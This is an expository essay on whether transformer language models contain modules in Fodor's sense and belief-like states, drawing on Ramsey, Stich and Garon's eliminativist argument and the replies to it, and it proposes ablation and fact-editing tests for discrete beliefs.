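# Whether neural networks divide into modules, and whether those modules could support beliefs

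## What modules, encapsulation and belief-like states are

In the simplest sense, a module is a part of a system that does a particular job and can be separated from the rest, like a car's alternator. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the early 1980s about how much of the human mind consists of modules, and the same question now arises for artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training adjusts a network's numbers, often billions of them, to improve its outputs, and any division of labour in the finished network is a by-product of this process rather than something people designed. One group of units might handle arithmetic and another grammar, or the same units might contribute to both.

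Whether a network divides into modules bears on whether it has anything like beliefs. A person who believes that Paris is in France has some internal state that affects their reasoning and behaviour. If a language model has states of that kind, they might be in one specialised part, in several parts at once, or in whatever connects the parts. The words "module", "encapsulated" and "belief" come from older debates about human minds and are easy to confuse, so it helps to define them before looking at any network.

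### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the anatomy of these networks in a form that suits the question of parts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token's position in the text. The stream passes through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"). Every layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. At any depth, then,

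stream = original token vector + the outputs of all the layers so far.

After the last layer the network converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token.

Training determines a network's weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while the network runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. An MLP layer consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is that neuron's activation. MLP layers process each position in the text separately.

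Attention heads move information between positions. Several of them run side by side in each attention layer. A head multiplies the stream at every position j by a matrix of weights, which yields a "value" vector v_j. For each position i it then forms a weighted average of these vectors,

r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where A_ij is how strongly position i attends to position j. Finally it multiplies r_i by another matrix and adds the outcome to the stream at position i. One set of weights determines where a head looks and a different set determines what it copies. The heads in a layer also act independently, so that the layer's output is simply the sum of theirs. Elhage and colleagues worked out their detailed results on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they counted their poor grip on MLP layers as a major weakness, but the anatomy is the same in large models.

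The residual stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and different layers can use different subspaces of it. A subspace is a set of directions in a layer's activity, and each direction may involve many of the individual numbers that make up that activity. A single attention head works with a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it.

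One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer network, as Elhage and colleagues point out, there are therefore a hundred earlier neurons for every dimension available to carry their results. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special role, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. Someone looking for parts in a transformer therefore cannot assume that a part is a neat set of neurons or coordinates.

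A transformer's architecture places few limits on what information each part can use. During a single pass, an earlier layer cannot read what a later layer writes, and a position cannot read from later positions in the text. Otherwise, any layer can in principle read anything that remains in the residual stream. If some part of a transformer is cut off from information held elsewhere, it must be because the learned weights make that part read from only some directions in the stream.

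### Ablation, probes and double dissociation

Researchers learn what a part of a network contributes mostly through ablation, which means removing or overwriting some of the network's activity or weights and then measuring what it can no longer do. The crudest version sets the chosen activations to zero. The rest of the network may never normally receive a zero there, so this may cause damage that has little to do with the part's function. Many experiments therefore use the part's average activation instead.

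Neurologists have long reasoned in a similar way from brain injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists selective impairments that follow from localised lesions in people whose cognition is otherwise normal. One is prosopagnosia, in which a patient can no longer recognise faces. Such a case suggests a separate module for faces, but it could also arise if recognising faces is just harder than recognising other things, because any damage to a single general system would then show up there first.

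In a double dissociation, damage to part A harms task A and spares task B, while damage to part B does the reverse. This pattern rules out, or at least greatly weakens, the explanation that one task is simply more demanding. Two of the disorders on the encyclopedia's list form such a pair. Patients with achromatopsia lose colour vision, while patients with akinetopsia lose the ability to see motion. If colour were merely the more demanding task, we would not expect to find people who can see colour but not motion. The same reasoning applies to networks, where an experimenter can also choose the lesion and undo it afterwards.

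A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the sentence the network is processing is true. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the network may not use it. To show that it does, researchers have to intervene on the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly.

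### Fodor's modules

The debate about human minds took its modern shape from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had something more demanding in mind than an alternator. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, declined to define "module" strictly and described a cluster of features that tend to occur together. There are nine of them:

1. Domain specificity: the system deals with a narrow class of inputs or questions.
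2. Mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it off, whether or not the person wants it to. Speakers of English cannot hear spoken English as mere noise.
3. Limited central accessibility: its intermediate steps are not open to consciousness or report.
4. Speed: it finishes in about half a second or less.
5. Informational encapsulation: while it works, it cannot consult information that the rest of the mind holds.
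6. Shallow outputs: its results are cheap to compute and not very specific. It might deliver the concept DOG, but not PROTON.
7. Fixed neural architecture: it has dedicated circuitry.
8. Characteristic breakdowns: damage can knock it out selectively.
9. Characteristic development: it matures on a regular schedule, as children's speech does.

A system can have these features to varying degrees, and Fodor called a system modular when it had them "to some interesting extent". He singled out encapsulation as perhaps the most important. Two years later, in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), he described it as essential and the other features as tending to accompany it.

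This is because Fodor was arguing against a view held by many psychologists, that perception is continuous with thinking because it involves inference. What we see goes well beyond what reaches the eye, so the perceiver must add something. Fodor agreed that perception involves inference, but he thought his opponents had confused making inferences with using what the perceiver knows. A reflex does neither. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you will blink, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you.

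Fodor distinguished three possibilities, in which perception has access to none, some or all of what the organism knows. He ruled out the first because perception involves inference, and inference needs premises. He used illusions to decide between the other two. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length have arrowheads that point in different directions, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after you have measured both. The visual system evidently has no access to what you learned from the ruler, even though that information is highly relevant. So perception is both inferential and encapsulated, like a special-purpose computer with its own database.

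Encapsulation also explains several of the other marks of modularity. A system that draws on little information can be fast, and its outputs will tend to be shallow because more specific ones take more computation. A system that has no access to its owner's desires will run whether or not its owner wants it to. Scientists can also study an encapsulated system without first having a theory of the entire mind.

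Researchers still dispute how far human perception is encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, people watch a mouth saying "ga" while a recording plays "ba", and they hear "da". Vision has changed what they hear, which seems to count against encapsulation. A defender can answer that speech perception is one system that takes in both sound and sight, so no information has crossed its boundary. That reply works less well for the double flash illusion, in which a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because no single specialised system obviously handles both. Encapsulation is therefore always relative to a boundary, which matters a good deal for neural networks because the experimenter usually chooses where to draw it.

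Another difficulty is that an outside influence on a system's final answer may not have entered at the stage being studied. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, which seemed to suggest that effort had changed what they saw. The effect disappeared when a follow-up study asked for estimates based on visual appearance alone, so the effort had probably influenced a later judgment rather than vision.

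### Specialised, domain specific, encapsulated

Later writers loosened the notion of a module, some so far that any functionally specialised mechanism would count. A permissive definition is fine, but results about modules in that sense do not carry over to modules in Fodor's sense.

Functional specialisation means that a part contributes much more to one kind of task than to others. Domain specificity means that the part deals with only one subject, such as faces or music. According to the essay *Attention and Encapsulation*, system A is encapsulated from system B when A has its own store of information and cannot access B's, even if B's information is highly relevant to A's task.

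The faculty of judgment, as Plato and Aristotle conceived of such faculties, is specialised but neither domain specific nor encapsulated. It is specialised because it produces judgments, whereas the imagination produces imaginings, an example used in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. It is not domain specific because it judges questions of mathematics, politics and geology alike. (Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, instead posited separate faculties for music and for mathematics.) It should not be encapsulated, because good judgment about almost anything may require a fact from almost any subject.

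The other two properties, domain specificity and encapsulation, can also occur separately. A program that answers only chess questions but can search the whole internet to do so is domain specific and unencapsulated. A device that takes any two premises of the form "P" and "if P then Q" and returns "Q", using no other information, is encapsulated but not domain specific, since its premises can be about anything.

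In network research, specialisation and domain specificity often occur together, because the tasks that researchers compare tend to differ in subject matter. A group of neurons that matters for arithmetic and hardly at all for translation is specialised and perhaps also domain specific. It need not be encapsulated, since it might draw on many kinds of information in the residual stream. Even a finding that the neurons did not use some piece of information would not show encapsulation, because they could still have access to it. A better test is to supply information relevant to the neurons' own task, confirm that the network holds it, and see whether the neurons still fail to use it. The Müller-Lyer illusion provides this kind of evidence for human vision, because the lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

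Fodor's seventh mark of a module is dedicated neural circuitry, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most cortical regions of any size take part in several different tasks. The fusiform face area, which scientists once thought was dedicated to faces, also responds to cars and birds. Two functions might therefore be distinct even if they share tissue. Similarly, two functions in a transformer might use many of the same neurons but different subspaces.

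### What makes a state a belief

A state must play a certain role to be a belief, and none of these properties has to do with belief as such. A spelling checker, for example, may be specialised and encapsulated, but nobody supposes that it believes anything.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) begin *Are Language Models Rational?* by distinguishing having a belief from carrying information. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about wildlife. A dictionary also carries information without knowing anything. Similarly, a language model may contain the information that Paris is the capital of France, and we may be able to extract it with a probe, but that alone isn't enough to show that the model believes it.

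Representing something is not enough for believing it either, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Imagining is also a kind of representing, but I can imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, whereas I would be mistaken if I believed it. Beliefs should also be consistent with each other. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not has to give up one of those beliefs. Finally, beliefs combine with each other and with desires to guide action. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the match is outdoors may infer that the match is off and stay at home. The same belief about the rain could instead lead someone to take an umbrella or joke about the weather, depending on what else they believe and want.

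Hofweber and colleagues argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no internal states whose purpose includes being true. Its states succeed when they help to match the statistics of the training data. Even if the model has built up a picture of the world as a means to that end, a false but simpler picture would succeed if it predicted the text better. They think this changes when developers train the model further on human ratings that reward truthful answers, because its states can then acquire truth as part of their purpose.

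The argument depends on the assumption that a state's standard of correctness comes from what training selected it for. The difference between the two kinds of model will matter less to anyone who cares only about what the state does now. The positive half of the argument also has a gap, because human raters reward what they take to be true, and when they are wrong the reward favors false claims.

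We can look for belief-like states without settling that dispute. Here, an internal state is belief-like if it represents something as true and guides what the system infers and does. The system need not be conscious, and each belief need not be a separate item with its own causal powers, a further claim that philosophers call propositional modularity. The system's beliefs also need not be perfectly consistent. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish irrational systems, such as a person with contradictory beliefs, from arational ones, such as a toaster, to which the norms of rationality do not apply. A model that contradicts itself might be either, so contradictions alone do not show that it lacks beliefs.

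### Three questions about a network

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that trained networks have separable parts. It also suggests that modularity may be a general principle of how intelligent systems are organised, since it appears in systems shaped by very different pressures. The case for this depends on how researchers find the parts and what happens when they damage them.

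Even if a network has such parts, they may not be encapsulated. A specialised part that can read everything in the residual stream would be a module in the sense that an alternator is one, but not in Fodor's sense, which requires encapsulation.

A further question is whether the parts of a network, or the channels that connect them, hold belief-like states. Fodor thought beliefs are formed outside the modules, in central systems that are not encapsulated. A network need not be organised the way he thought the mind is. Its belief-like states, if it has any, could lie within a specialised part, in a store that many parts read, or in several stores whose contents are not fully consistent.

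## The view that beliefs must be discrete and that distributed networks lack them

We can ask where a neural network keeps its beliefs only if it can have beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that ordinary people think of beliefs as separate items, each with its own effects, and that many neural networks contain no such items. They were interested in the human mind rather than machines, and concluded that if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs either.

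Connectionism is the attempt to explain the mind with networks of simple units. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by citing their beliefs and desires. Eliminativism about beliefs is the thesis that there are none. Stich had already connected these ideas in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on the work of the connectionist Paul Smolensky. The 1990 argument is that if human memory works like the networks Ramsey and colleagues described, then people have no beliefs. They did not try to show that it does work that way, because they thought it was too early to tell. They expected some critics of connectionism to argue instead that people obviously have beliefs, so human memory must work in some other way.

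### What ordinary talk of belief assumes

Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for a set of claims about beliefs and desires. These states are functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose them one at a time and that one can be active while another is inactive. They are also semantically interpretable, which means that each has a content, such as that the train will be late, and has its effects because of that content. Finally, they cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. These claims do not require modules in Fodor's sense, because a mind with no encapsulated systems could still hold its beliefs as separate items.

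The simplest reason to think that common sense treats beliefs as discrete is that we can make sense of someone forgetting just one. Suppose Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. That may be unusual, but it makes sense. Ramsey and colleagues allowed that a belief may need a background of other beliefs, since nobody could believe that their car keys are in the refrigerator without knowing something about cars and refrigerators. They claimed only that, given that background, a person can gain or lose one belief while keeping the rest.

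Even this is slightly too strong. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, considered a case in which Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone. He also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone, which we would normally count as further beliefs. Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, likewise held that common sense treats beliefs as moderately connected but still partly discrete. A sensible version of the claim therefore lets closely related beliefs change together, as long as unrelated ones stay the same.

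Other cases concern which belief or desire caused an action. Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she believes that she can do either at her office. According to common sense, she may have gone to the office only because she wanted to see her assistant, even though the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day.

Inferences work the same way. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to reach that conclusion. We normally suppose there is a fact about which one he used, and that he may have used only the belief about the train.

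Psychologists' older models of memory fit the view that beliefs are discrete. In a semantic network of the kind Collins and Quillian developed, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one of these nodes without changing the rest of the network. A search through the network can also end without activating the proposition that cats have paws, in which case that memory clearly had no role in it.

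### Two small networks

The networks that Ramsey and colleagues had in mind differ from this in two ways. They store information in a widely distributed form, so that no particular weights or units hold a particular proposition. They are also subsymbolic, a term from Smolensky, meaning that their individual hidden units do not stand for anything we would naturally put into words. In Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, the numbers in such a system correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Ramsey and colleagues limited their argument to networks meant as an account of the mind itself, in competition with semantic networks, and not merely of the hardware on which something like a semantic network might run.

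They built an example, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to classify sixteen propositions, ten of them true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six false, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each proposition as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. Dogs were 11000011 and fur was 00001111. An output near 1 meant "true" and an output near 0 meant "false". Training adjusted the weights, and a constant called a bias for each hidden and output unit, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

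Hidden unit k works like a neuron in an MLP layer, with its bias added to the total:

h_k = σ(Σ_j w_kj x_j + b_k),

where x_j is the jth digit of the proposition, w_kj is a weight, b_k is the bias and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output unit does the same with the four hidden values. Every proposition thus passes through the same four hidden units and the same four weights to the output. The codes for dogs, cats and fish all begin with 11, so the weights from the first two input units also affect the answer to every proposition. If we change any one of these weights, all sixteen outputs will shift at least slightly.

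Network A also gave the right answers about two propositions that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", so it had evidently learned something about the pattern among the facts. In one sense, it had stored the information that dogs have fur. But Ramsey and colleagues could find no part of the network that stored that information in particular, and they thought it made no sense to ask whether the information had played a causal role when the network answered a question about cats.

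They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions plus one more, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add one node. The differences between the two trained networks were "many and widespread", and no identifiable part of Network B corresponded to the new proposition.

In common-sense psychology, people who believe that dogs have fur form a natural group, about whom one can make general predictions. Countless networks, each trained on a slightly different list, could store the same information. Ramsey and colleagues also concluded from the comparison that these networks have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe, except that they all store it.

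However, the widespread differences between the two networks' weights do not show that the added proposition required them, because networks that start from different random weights will usually end up with different weights even if they train on identical data. A fairer test would start from the trained Network A and look for the smallest change that adds the new fact without disturbing the old ones.

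### The argument in steps

Ramsey and colleagues' argument can be put as follows:

1. According to folk psychology, beliefs are functionally discrete states with contents, and each can cause some inferences and actions while playing no part in others.
2. A network that stores information in a distributed, subsymbolic form has no states of this kind.
3. So if such networks are the best account of human memory, nothing in human memory is much like a belief as folk psychology conceives of it.
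4. If the best theory of some subject contains nothing much like the things an older theory described, then those things do not exist.
5. Therefore, if such networks are the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs.

Step 4 is needed because a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus's theory still included planets. Caloric, the elastic fluid once supposed to be heat, was dropped because nothing in the later theory of moving molecules resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues thought beliefs would turn out to be like caloric. They admitted that there is no precise test for how much resemblance is enough, and called it a judgment call.

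One of them, Stich, soon lost confidence in this step. In *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), he argued that, on the eliminativist's own account, whether beliefs exist depends on whether the word "belief" still refers to anything once most of what we say with it has proved false. On a strict theory of reference, a few mistakes would be enough to show that beliefs don't exist, but the same reasoning would rule out nearly everything else that science describes. On a lenient theory, even phlogiston exists, since we could say that the word always referred to oxygen and that earlier chemists were wrong about its properties. Stich came to suspect that our intuitions about reference don't settle such cases, which would make eliminativism neither true nor false.

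He doubts that "there are no beliefs" follows from "nothing in the network is much like a belief". Step 2 could still be true, and it is the step most relevant to artificial networks.

### Whether the activity of a network contains beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues may have looked for discrete states in the wrong place. Clark (1990), in *Connectionist minds*, appealed to cluster analysis, which can find order in a network's activity even when its weights look disordered. A researcher records the hidden units' activity for each input, then groups the inputs whose patterns are most alike. Two networks with quite different weights may group their inputs in the same way, so they could share a state that nobody would find by comparing the weights.

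Ramsey and colleagues had considered a simpler version of this idea, in which a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A received "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units had the values (21, 75, 73, 12), which we can treat as a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point. They objected that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activity exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A network also has at most one such pattern at a time.

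The natural response is to identify the lasting belief with the network's disposition to produce the right pattern when the proposition comes up. A disposition can last while it isn't being exercised, as sugar stays soluble when there is no water nearby. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that these dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes, because in Network A the same weights underlie the dispositions to respond to different propositions. If Clouseau's memory worked like that, nothing would distinguish relying on his belief about the train from relying on his belief about the hotel.

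The objection that beliefs last longer than activity is less persuasive than this point about causes. Egan noted that the rival view, on which beliefs are sentences in an internal code, does not treat all beliefs alike either. Nobody can store a sentence for everything they believe, so its defenders identify some beliefs with stored sentences and others with dispositions. The claim that a network has only one pattern at a time also matters less for a transformer than for Network A, because one pattern in the residual stream could carry many separate pieces of information in different subspaces.

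Clark also tried to show that beliefs can be separate causes without being stored in separate parts. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. On Clark's account, as Stich reported it, the belief that there has been a crash caused the call because the person would not have called without it, while the belief that cats have fur did not because the person would have called anyway. We can evaluate such claims regardless of how the brain or network stores the information.

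Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and not on his belief about the hotel. Without the belief about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not the cause. People often have a spare reason like this, so the problem is serious for the simple version of the test. An experimenter working on an artificial network can do better by keeping the spare reason from having any effect.

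### Whether a belief could be a higher-level property

Smolensky also defends belief, against the claim that networks which store the same fact have nothing useful in common. He argues in *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1995) that beliefs are real properties of a network at a higher level than its individual weights. A predicate is projectable if it supports general laws, like "is made of copper" and unlike "is in my pocket".

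The simplest possible network shows why such a property need not be mysterious. If there are no hidden units, the network answers "true" to proposition p whenever

w · x_p + b > t,

where w is the list of weights, x_p is the code for the proposition, b is the bias and t is a threshold. All the networks that store p therefore lie on one side of a boundary in the space of possible weights. They may differ in every single weight and still share this property, which is easy to state in the language of connectionism. Hidden units make the region's shape more complicated, but there is still a region.

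A defender of the original argument can accept all this and still ask what being in a region causes. A network in the regions for both the closed hotel and the cancelled train has both properties all the time, and neither switches on when Clouseau uses the corresponding belief. *Reply to Clark and Smolensky* (Stich and Warfield 1995) addresses both defences of belief. By then Stich was also not convinced, more broadly, that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them, and he referred readers to this reply on that point.

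### Distributed storage with separate effects

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attacked step 2. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. They offered a counterexample, which Egan describes as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

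If two units have activities a and b, one piece of information can raise or lower the sum a + b while another raises or lowers the difference a − b. Both units then carry both pieces of information, but a later unit that computes only the sum will respond to the first and ignore the second. In the terms used for transformers, the two pieces of information share neurons but occupy different subspaces.

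One answer is that whatever acts separately in such a network is not distributed, because we have found a description on which it is discrete. This saves step 2, but it makes "distributed" mean something like "not discrete on any description". Observing that every unit contributes to many propositions is then not enough to show that a network is distributed, and that observation was the main evidence Ramsey and colleagues gave about Network A.

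The word "distributed" also covers two different kinds of storage. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but an engineer who knows the addresses can still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues discussed this case. In Network A, by contrast, the same weights store many propositions at once, which philosophers call superposed storage. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argued that if there is a problem with explaining behaviour by particular stored items, it comes from superposition rather than distribution.

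Even superposed storage may allow a change to one item alone. Network A has 68 weights and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers. If y_i is the output for proposition i, a small change d to these numbers alters y_i by about ∇y_i · d, where ∇y_i records how sensitive the output is to each number. To alter one output and hold the other fifteen steady, d must make this product zero for the fifteen and nonzero for the one. Such a change will generally exist, because there are 73 numbers to adjust and only fifteen constraints.

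This does not show that Network A has discrete beliefs. The change needed to alter one answer by itself depends on what else the network stores, and it may not correspond to anything in the network's normal operation. We might be able to make such a change even though no separate state had been producing the answer. Folk psychology, as Ramsey and colleagues describe it, requires that a belief can both change and have effects on its own.

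### Whether folk psychology says anything about architecture

Egan and Bogdan challenged step 1. Egan granted that folk psychology treats beliefs as discrete internal causes, but denied that it implies anything about how the mind realises them. Geneticists can treat a gene as a discrete cause of sickle cell anaemia even if its chemical structure does not count as one item in biochemistry. Beliefs might likewise be discrete in psychology but have no discrete counterpart in a theory of networks.

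Egan supported this with facts about the people who use folk psychology. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven, but there is no evidence that they have any view about what structure a belief requires. Adults largely agree about who believes what, although most have no idea what beliefs consist of. She held that folk psychology would be false only in bizarre circumstances, for instance if Martians were remotely controlling most people's bodies, so that people's behaviour did not come from their own internal states.

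Bogdan argued in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* that connectionism does not threaten common sense on either of two readings of propositional modularity. On the weak reading, something in the head must implement beliefs, much as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. That may be part of common sense, but no discovery about networks could refute it. On the strong reading, the architecture itself must consist of discrete, sentence-like items. Connectionism could refute that, but Bogdan saw no reason to think common sense is committed to it. We can say that David believes the sand is hot whether David is an adult, a small child or a chimpanzee, without supposing that he has our language or concepts. Similarly, we say both that a woman saw the boat and that she saw that the boat was approaching, without supposing that she has one visual system for objects and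 another for facts.

These objections work against anyone who infers from ordinary talk that a belief must occupy its own patch of brain or its own set of weights. They are weaker against the Clouseau example. If there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the train or his belief about the hotel, then whatever realises the two beliefs must let one operate without the other. This constrains how the mind works, though it leaves open what beliefs are made of. The gene is not a counterexample, because geneticists can distinguish one gene's effects from those of other genes. Egan's point is best understood as allowing us to look for separate effects at any level of description, including levels at which the parts are spread across the whole network.

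Clark later went further and denied that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. This position owes something to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, reports that Clark then added two conditions to exclude robots that merely look up their responses in a giant table. A believer must be able to judge that it has misapplied a concept, and must sometimes have conscious experiences that involve the concept. Stich answered that his cat surely fails the first condition, but that many people in his family would insist the cat has beliefs. He also thought that philosophers, himself included, had been too ready to assert what ordinary people think, and that the question needed experiments.

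### What the argument predicts for a language model

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden discrete code in networks like theirs, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought it was up to their critics to find it. Modern language models are a good place to look, because researchers can record all of a model's activity and change any of its weights. If language models store information in the way the argument requires, the argument predicts that researchers cannot assign any part of a model's weights or activity to one belief and change it alone. "Part" must include subspaces and combinations of weights, since otherwise the prediction would be true just because each neuron has several functions.

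Suppose researchers think they have found the part of a model that makes it treat kangaroos as marsupials, and they alter it. The model should now deny that kangaroos are marsupials however the question is worded, and stop drawing conclusions that depend on their being marsupials, because a state that affected its answer to only one wording would hardly be a belief. Its answers about wombats and train timetables should stay the same. The researchers would have to say before the experiment which other beliefs they expect to change, because otherwise they could excuse any side effect as a change in a related belief. Experiments that edit single facts in language models provide this kind of evidence.

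A model may also hold information only in its activity. If a prompt mentions that Henry's keys are in the refrigerator, the model can use that fact for the rest of the conversation without any change to its weights. To apply the same test here, researchers would overwrite the part of the activity that carries this fact and see whether the model still uses everything else in the prompt.

To test whether a belief can cause a conclusion on its own, we could give a model Clouseau's evidence and record its activity while it infers that the butler is lying. We would then remove the information about the train, while keeping the activity that carries the hotel information fixed at its original values so that it cannot compensate. If the model no longer draws the conclusion, the train information was a cause of it. If removing the hotel information from the original run makes no difference, that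 information played no part. A model that showed this pattern on some occasions and the reverse on others would have the kind of separate causes that Ramsey and colleagues said distributed networks lack.

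## Where other accounts of the mind place belief

A language model might fail these tests because every change to one of its beliefs disturbs many others and no conclusion depends on one belief in particular. This would show that the model has no beliefs only if beliefs have to be discrete, and many philosophers do not require this. Fodor cared more about what information a belief-forming system can use. Others divide a person's beliefs among several stores that only partly share their contents, and some hold that a believer needs no particular internal layout. Depending on which view a researcher accepted, they would look for beliefs in different places in a network, or would not look at its parts at all.

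### Fodor's argument about central systems

In Fodor's account, input systems such as vision turn sensory data into hypotheses about the world. Central systems then determine what the person believes and pass the results to the systems that control behaviour. If you look at the Müller-Lyer figure after measuring it, vision still supplies the hypothesis that one line is longer, but your central systems reject it because they can also use your measurement.

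Fodor argued that no module could do the work of a central system. His reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, comes to this:

1. Central systems fix beliefs, which means that they settle what a person believes.
2. Fixing a belief is isotropic and Quinean.
3. No informationally encapsulated system can carry out a process of that kind.
4. Modules are informationally encapsulated.
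5. Therefore, central systems are not modules.

A process is isotropic if anything the person knows may turn out to be relevant to it. Fodor's example was that botany constrains astronomy, if only we could think of a way to connect them. The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a real case from the nineteenth century, when physicists' estimates of the sun's age seemed to leave too little time for natural selection. Everyday beliefs are similar. Someone wondering whether a friend is at home might draw on the weather, the football fixtures or news of a train strike, and nobody could list in advance every fact that might help.

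A process is Quinean (after the philosopher W. V. Quine) if it depends on properties of the whole body of belief, such as how simple it is. Suppose your keys are missing. You might have left them in a coat, or a burglar might have broken in, taken only the keys and locked up afterwards. Both hypotheses fit the evidence, but accepting the burglar hypothesis would complicate your beliefs and require you to revise more of them. An encapsulated system could not compare the two hypotheses in this way, because it could not consult most of your beliefs.

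Step 2 is the weakest, because Fodor's evidence for it came from science and he assumed that ordinary thinking works in much the same way. Scientists work in large communities and can spend decades on a question, while someone may decide in a second whether a friend is at home. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the argument requires only that central processes be fairly global, and it is hard to deny that a fact about almost any subject can change a person's mind about almost any other.

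A more practical objection is that nobody has time to consult everything they know. The frame problem, as cognitive scientists call it, is the difficulty of deciding when to stop considering evidence. *Framing the web* (Stephens, 2014) argues that belief revision cannot work in the holistic way philosophers tend to describe, because people have limited time and computing power. But a central system could have access to every belief without consulting all of them, just as a library's readers can borrow any book without reading the whole collection. It could therefore be unencapsulated and still finish on time. This reply does not explain how the system finds the few beliefs that matter.

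Fodor doubted that science would explain how people form beliefs. If every process can access all the data, he thought, there is little reason for different functions to occupy different parts of the brain. Researchers would also find no simple subsystems that behave much the same in isolation as they do within the whole system. He summed this up by saying that the more global a process is, the less anyone understands it, which he called the "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science".

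Fodor's argument suggests that damaging parts of a transformer would reveal specialised machinery for handling the input but much less for deciding what is true. Finding specialised parts that contribute to reasoning would not refute the argument, because a specialised part can still have access to all the network's information. The argument would face a serious problem if the parts that determine what the model treats as true turned out to be encapsulated. Fodor's pessimism about studying central systems is also less compelling for artificial networks, because researchers can examine them in far more detail than brains.

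### Information that the believer cannot use

If Fodor is right, input systems hold a good deal of information that the person does not believe. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had already given a name to states of this kind, twelve years before the argument with Ramsey and Garon that beliefs must be discrete. A subdoxastic state helps to cause beliefs but is not itself a belief. ("Doxastic" means "having to do with belief".)

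His main example was grammar. English speakers can usually tell whether a new sentence is grammatical, but few can say how they know. Some mechanism in their heads probably stores information about the rules, but it seems wrong to say that they believe those rules.

Depth perception is another example. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section appeared to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers' visual systems must have measured the mismatch between the two images, but the viewers knew only that some dots looked closer than others.

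Stich thought beliefs have two features that these states lack. First, people can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. When they can't, as with Freud's unconscious beliefs, some mechanism is supposed to be blocking the normal route to awareness. Second, beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable other beliefs. Someone who believes it is Tuesday can use that belief to work out whether the bins need to go out, whether the museum is open or whether a witness is lying.

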